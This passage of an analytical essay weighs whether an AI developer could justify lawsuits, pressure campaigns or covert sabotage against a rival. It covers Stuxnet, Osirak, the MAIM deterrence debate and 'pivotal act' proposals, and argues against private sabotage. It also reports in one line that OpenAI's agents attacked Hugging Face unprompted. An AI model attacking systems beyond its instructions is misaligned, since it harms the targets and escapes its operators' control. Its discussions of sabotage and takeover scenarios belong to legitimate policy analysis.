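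OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind the critics. Edison's and Facebook's campaigns show why a company might suspect a competitor. But Encode and the Midas Project said that Musk didn't fund them. A small group may also have to spend much of its budget on lawyers to answer a subpoena. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

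The Supreme Court recognised in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) that forcing a group to reveal its members can expose them to retaliation. A campaign group can protect its supporters and still address suspicion that the target's competitors are funding it, by publishing its large donors and refusing money from those competitors. If S wants people to believe an independent group's criticism of R, S shouldn't fund the group.

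### Threats and violence

Pressure on suppliers can work very well when it frightens them. From 1999 a British campaign, Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, tried to close the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences by pressuring its banks, insurers and other business partners. Some activists sent threats and damaged property, and in 2001 masked men beat the managing director outside his home. So many firms dropped the company that the British government had to arrange banking and insurance for it. Courts in Britain and the United States later jailed leading campaigners, and the company survived.

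AI companies have faced threats too. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because of a threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack.

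Such violence also harms the campaigners' cause. R's employees are best placed to report its failures, and they are less likely to confide in a movement that frightens them.

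## Covert sabotage

Sabotage here means secretly or forcibly damaging a rival's work, such as by breaking into its computers or destroying its equipment. Unlike public criticism, it gives R no chance to answer. Contest theory uses the word more loosely, for almost anything one competitor does to hold back another.

Sabotage is a crime almost everywhere. Under US federal law, deliberately damaging a company's computers can bring up to ten years in prison for a first offence, and English law allows a life sentence for the most serious attacks. S would also have to deceive R, the police and most of its own staff for as long as the sabotage had to stay secret.

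More fundamentally, nobody else can check S's judgement. A judge can dismiss S's lawsuit and a cloud provider can ignore its warnings, but S can commit sabotage without anyone's agreement, so the unilateralist's curse applies fully.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have more experience with sabotage than companies do, and their attacks on nuclear programmes are the best evidence of how much time sabotage can gain. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and describes such attacks as relatively rare.

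During the Second World War, Germany got its heavy water, which some reactors need, from a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. A British attempt to land engineers by glider in 1942 failed, and about forty men died. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, destroying about 500 kg of it and killing nobody. The Germans had the plant running again within months. American bombers hit it that November, killing about twenty civilians. When the Germans tried to ship their remaining stock home in February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry, killing 18 people.

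It took a year of repeated attacks to cut off the supply, and Germany wasn't close to a bomb. Its army had concluded in 1942 that it couldn't build one in time to affect the war, and its scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies hindered their experiments but probably didn't prevent a weapon. The Allies couldn't have known that, and they were already at war with Germany, so it was reasonable to act on a small chance.

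In June 1981, Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single bombing raid before it began operating. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route, but a decade later the country was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability, despite gross inefficiency.

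In her account, which The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises, the earlier programme was drifting, its political support was "inconsistent at best", and its reactor was poorly designed for making weapons. Israel therefore destroyed a reactor that was ill-suited to producing a bomb, and gave Iraq a much stronger reason to want one. Peter Ford, who studied the raid for the US Air Force, thinks such strikes mainly gain time and international attention. He expects later ones to work less well, because the target learns to disperse and protect its facilities.

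Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It probably affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI.

Estimates of how much time Iran lost differ widely. The New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found little evidence of any lasting delay, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. She argued that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses. The worm also infected around 100,000 computers, most of them unrelated to enrichment. If governments with spies and inspectors'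 reports can't tell whether they gained two years or nothing, S would struggle to measure how much it had slowed R.

A negotiated limit is easier to measure than covert sabotage. In 2015 Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and international inspectors confirmed that it did. That agreement was fragile too, since the United States left three years later.

### Deterring states by threatening their AI projects

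A state may not need to carry out sabotage if the threat is enough. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a system based on such threats with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. A state might be able to dominate all the others if it alone controlled superintelligence, or might endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore threaten to disable any project that seemed close to superintelligence, and each state would hold back its own project because it expected the others to act on their threats. The threatened actions would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks,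 then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

For this to work, states have to see what their rivals are building, be able to stop it, and keep the conflict from growing into a war. Critics dispute all three conditions, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

### Seeing what a rival is building

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they may still not learn how close a project is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials because much of the advance was in its algorithms. Arnold also argues that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report, that it may be spread over many laboratories, and that a state spying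 to monitor a rival can use what it finds to catch up.

Mistakes could go either way. In Arnold's example, American officials see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or they miss a new design and do nothing. False alarms may outnumber real ones even when intelligence agencies are good at detection. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has crossed the line, and that the agencies detect 90% of real crossings but also raise an alarm in 10% of harmless cases. Only about 32% of alarms would then be real.

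The right threshold for sabotage is also unclear. Hendrycks and his co-authors would set it at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human researchers. MIRI objects that this is very late to intervene and that a state could approach the threshold gradually, never taking a step large enough to justify an attack. It also finds the proposal circular, because states would need inspections to know when to make a threat, but would have to make a threat to get inspections.

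Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their plan.

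That last reply is fair, but it doesn't make the threats work better. The objection about gradual progress has also become stronger since 2025. By September 2026, Amodei was arguing that AI had already begun to speed up its own development, and no government had treated any point in that process as crossing a line.

### Stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy for a state to disrupt. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather put into racing.

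MIRI replies that sabotage can disrupt AI development without preventing it. A developer that notices something wrong with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Its hardware may also be of several kinds and spread across several places, so an attack is unlikely to reach all of it. David Abecassis, who wrote the analysis, had seen American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotage each other in war games about AI, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

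Researchers could also keep improving their algorithms while their data centres were out of action. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence might slow AI for a while but is unlikely to halt it permanently. They also expect developers to use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own defences. If that made covert attacks impractical, a state could only threaten missile strikes.

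The threat of sabotage may not deter a state if the sabotage would only slow its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Carrying on is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping it for good. Stuxnet fell far short of that. If sabotage is less reliable, rivals would have to deter the state by also threatening something else it values, which makes war more likely.

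Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If a state knows that rivals will attack a recursion specifically, it may choose a less dangerous method. If it hardens its data centres instead, it has less to spend on research and reveals that it intends to race regardless of objections. This is the more convincing part of their reply, though a state might also harden its data centres just to prevent theft.

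### Keeping the conflict small

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with nuclear weapons. A country can see missiles coming, usually knows who fired them and can be confident of striking back. It may not know who is behind a cyberattack, and its own attempt to disable a rival's AI may fail. A saboteur also risks retaliation. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might rather risk American domination than attempt sabotage.

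Hendrycks and Khoja say nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for judging their plan. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, while their plan depends on disabling a project before it succeeds, so a state can fear losing its project without knowing who might sabotage it. But the victim may still retaliate, and if it doesn't know whom to blame, it may retaliate against the wrong country.

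There is also the danger of pre-emptive attacks. Arnold describes how a government that thinks its rival is about to strike may strike first, and how the rival, knowing this, has even more reason to hurry. Building data centres far from cities would reduce the number of deaths but wouldn't remove the temptation to strike first.

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state trying to dominate everyone is the aggressor, and that rivals who threaten to sabotage it are defending themselves. They expect governments to accept this argument as they come to understand the technology. For now, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, most people regard training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous.

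### A route to a halt, or to a war

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a world of threatened sabotage with three alternatives. They rate the danger of war in that world as high, of losing control of AI as medium and of misuse as low. They think such a world could be stable only if each state can detect and stop a dangerous project faster than a rival can complete one in secret. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let other governments in. Repeated attacks might also use up the available methods, as each side fixed the weaknesses the other had exploited.

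States could make the situation more stable by letting each other monitor their data centres, and by dismantling some of them so that a secret project would take longer. These measures would put in place most of what is needed for an agreed halt, the outcome Barnett and Scher want. Abecassis would set the threshold for intervention earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because these are easier to see than a model's abilities. An earlier threshold would delay some of the benefits of AI.

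In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for an international agreement to stop frontier AI development, whose members should, as a last resort, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant governments enforcing a published rule, which is very different from a company secretly attacking a competitor.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure where deterrence leads. Governments have to believe in the danger before they will respond to the threat, and there may always be an official who hasn't understood the arrangement. But a race without deterrence could also end in war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing would make a war over Taiwan more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't tell which path carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and nobody else has good evidence either.

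More recent American proposals emphasize surviving attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival gains less by attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and recommends that the US government commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals or sabotages American AI. These plans conflict with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable.

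### Whether companies could do the same

A company can't copy this system. Deterrence works only if the target knows about the threat, but if S told R that it would disable R's servers unless R stopped a project, S would be confessing to a crime. If S kept its plan secret, R would have no reason to hold back, and the sabotage would lack the deterrent effect that was supposed to justify it. S also has no diplomats to calm a dispute and no treaty to offer at the end of it.

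A well-known covert campaign by one company against another shows how hard such campaigns are to keep secret. In the early 1990s, British Airways staff accessed the passenger records of Virgin Atlantic, a much smaller competitor, and used them to approach its customers. A public relations consultant also passed damaging stories about Virgin and its founder, Richard Branson, to the press. Virgin learned part of this from a man who had worked on the British Airways team before changing employers. When Branson complained, British Airways suggested that he only wanted publicity, and he sued for libel.

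In January 1993 British Airways apologised in court and paid £610,000 in damages, plus legal costs that reportedly came to about £3 million. It maintained that its directors had not been party to any concerted campaign. Virgin had been short of money, and Branson had sold his record company in 1992 partly to keep the airline going. But a recession and the Gulf War had also reduced its passenger numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much the campaign contributed to its money problems. Virgin survived, and the affair brought it a great deal of sympathetic publicity.

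AI researchers change employers at least as readily as airline staff, so anyone at S who knew about an attack on R might be working for R a year later.

### The harm done by planning it

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, AI safety researcher Critch (2022) argues that a developer does damage just by intending to use force. Critch was answering people who thought the first team to build a safe, human-level AI should use it to shut down every other project by hacking, destroying hardware or making threats. They call a single intervention that changes humanity's course a "pivotal act".

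A team planning covert sabotage would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would stop wanting to work with it. Its members would grow suspicious of new colleagues who doubted the plan, and if they ever got a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before someone stopped them. Competitors would hear about the plan from departing staff and, fearing for their property and even their physical safety, would race harder and take more risks. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, the leader can take fewer precautions the more the teams dread each other's success.

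Critch also argues that even if someone must stop dangerous projects, it needn't be a competing developer acting alone. A company that discovers an alarming capability can demonstrate it to neutral outsiders and help them write rules. Critch is open to humanity developing ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency but doesn't want AI developers to be in charge of them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that several states and companies could each build a part of such a system, so that none could impose it alone.

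Yudkowsky holds nearly the opposite view of what would work. As Critch quotes him, he thinks no mild action by one developer could stop all the others from building a fatal AI later, and he uses "burn all GPUs" (the chips that run AI) as a deliberately frank example of the scale required. In reply, he asked Critch who would control the shared system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

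He is right that a shared system would also need force behind it. Another reader wrote that supporters of a pivotal act had considered governments but didn't expect to persuade them. Their pessimism was more plausible in 2022 than after the summer of 2026, when the US government halted sales of Anthropic's best models.

### Why extreme danger doesn't rescue the case

Someone could accept Critch's argument and still think sabotage is better than extinction. If a catastrophe were nearly certain and hours away, and no authority could be reached, the ethics of defensive harm might permit even a private person to shut the system down. But the more pessimistic S is about AI in general, the less it gains by attacking one company. Suppose every developer has a 0.95 chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first. Replacing R with any other developer leaves the overall risk at 0.95. Only stopping everyone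 would help, and S can't do that in secret. Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone, wants a treaty and has publicly opposed violence by individuals.

Sabotage makes most sense if R is far worse than the others and a short delay would prevent a catastrophe, but S would need to be unusually confident of both. S would also need to know what effects the sabotage would have. A developer may not notice everything that has gone wrong with a model, and a sabotaged model could be more dangerous than the one R meant to build. As with a mass departure of R's careful employees, a rise of only two percentage points in R's chance of causing a catastrophe could cancel the benefit of slowing it.

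If outsiders may have interfered with a model, R's safety staff also can't be sure whether its strange behaviour comes from bad goals it learned in training. A real warning then becomes easier to dismiss as an attack.

R might also blame the wrong attacker. An American developer that found its systems damaged would probably suspect China first. If the US government had promised to punish foreign sabotage, S could accidentally start an international crisis. Because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, investigators also have to consider that no person ordered the attack.

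These practical reasons explain why even writers who consider AI an extreme danger mostly reject private sabotage. Some of these reasons apply even if S is never caught. Safety researchers need to examine a company's most sensitive systems, and so would the outside evaluators Amodei wants. If R caught S sabotaging it for the sake of safety, R would have good reason to deny both groups that access.

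The same is true of an employee of R who is tempted to sabotage the work. She can openly refuse to do the work or take her evidence to a regulator. Either way, R's managers learn that someone who understands the system thinks it is unsafe, but they learn only that something broke if she damages it secretly.
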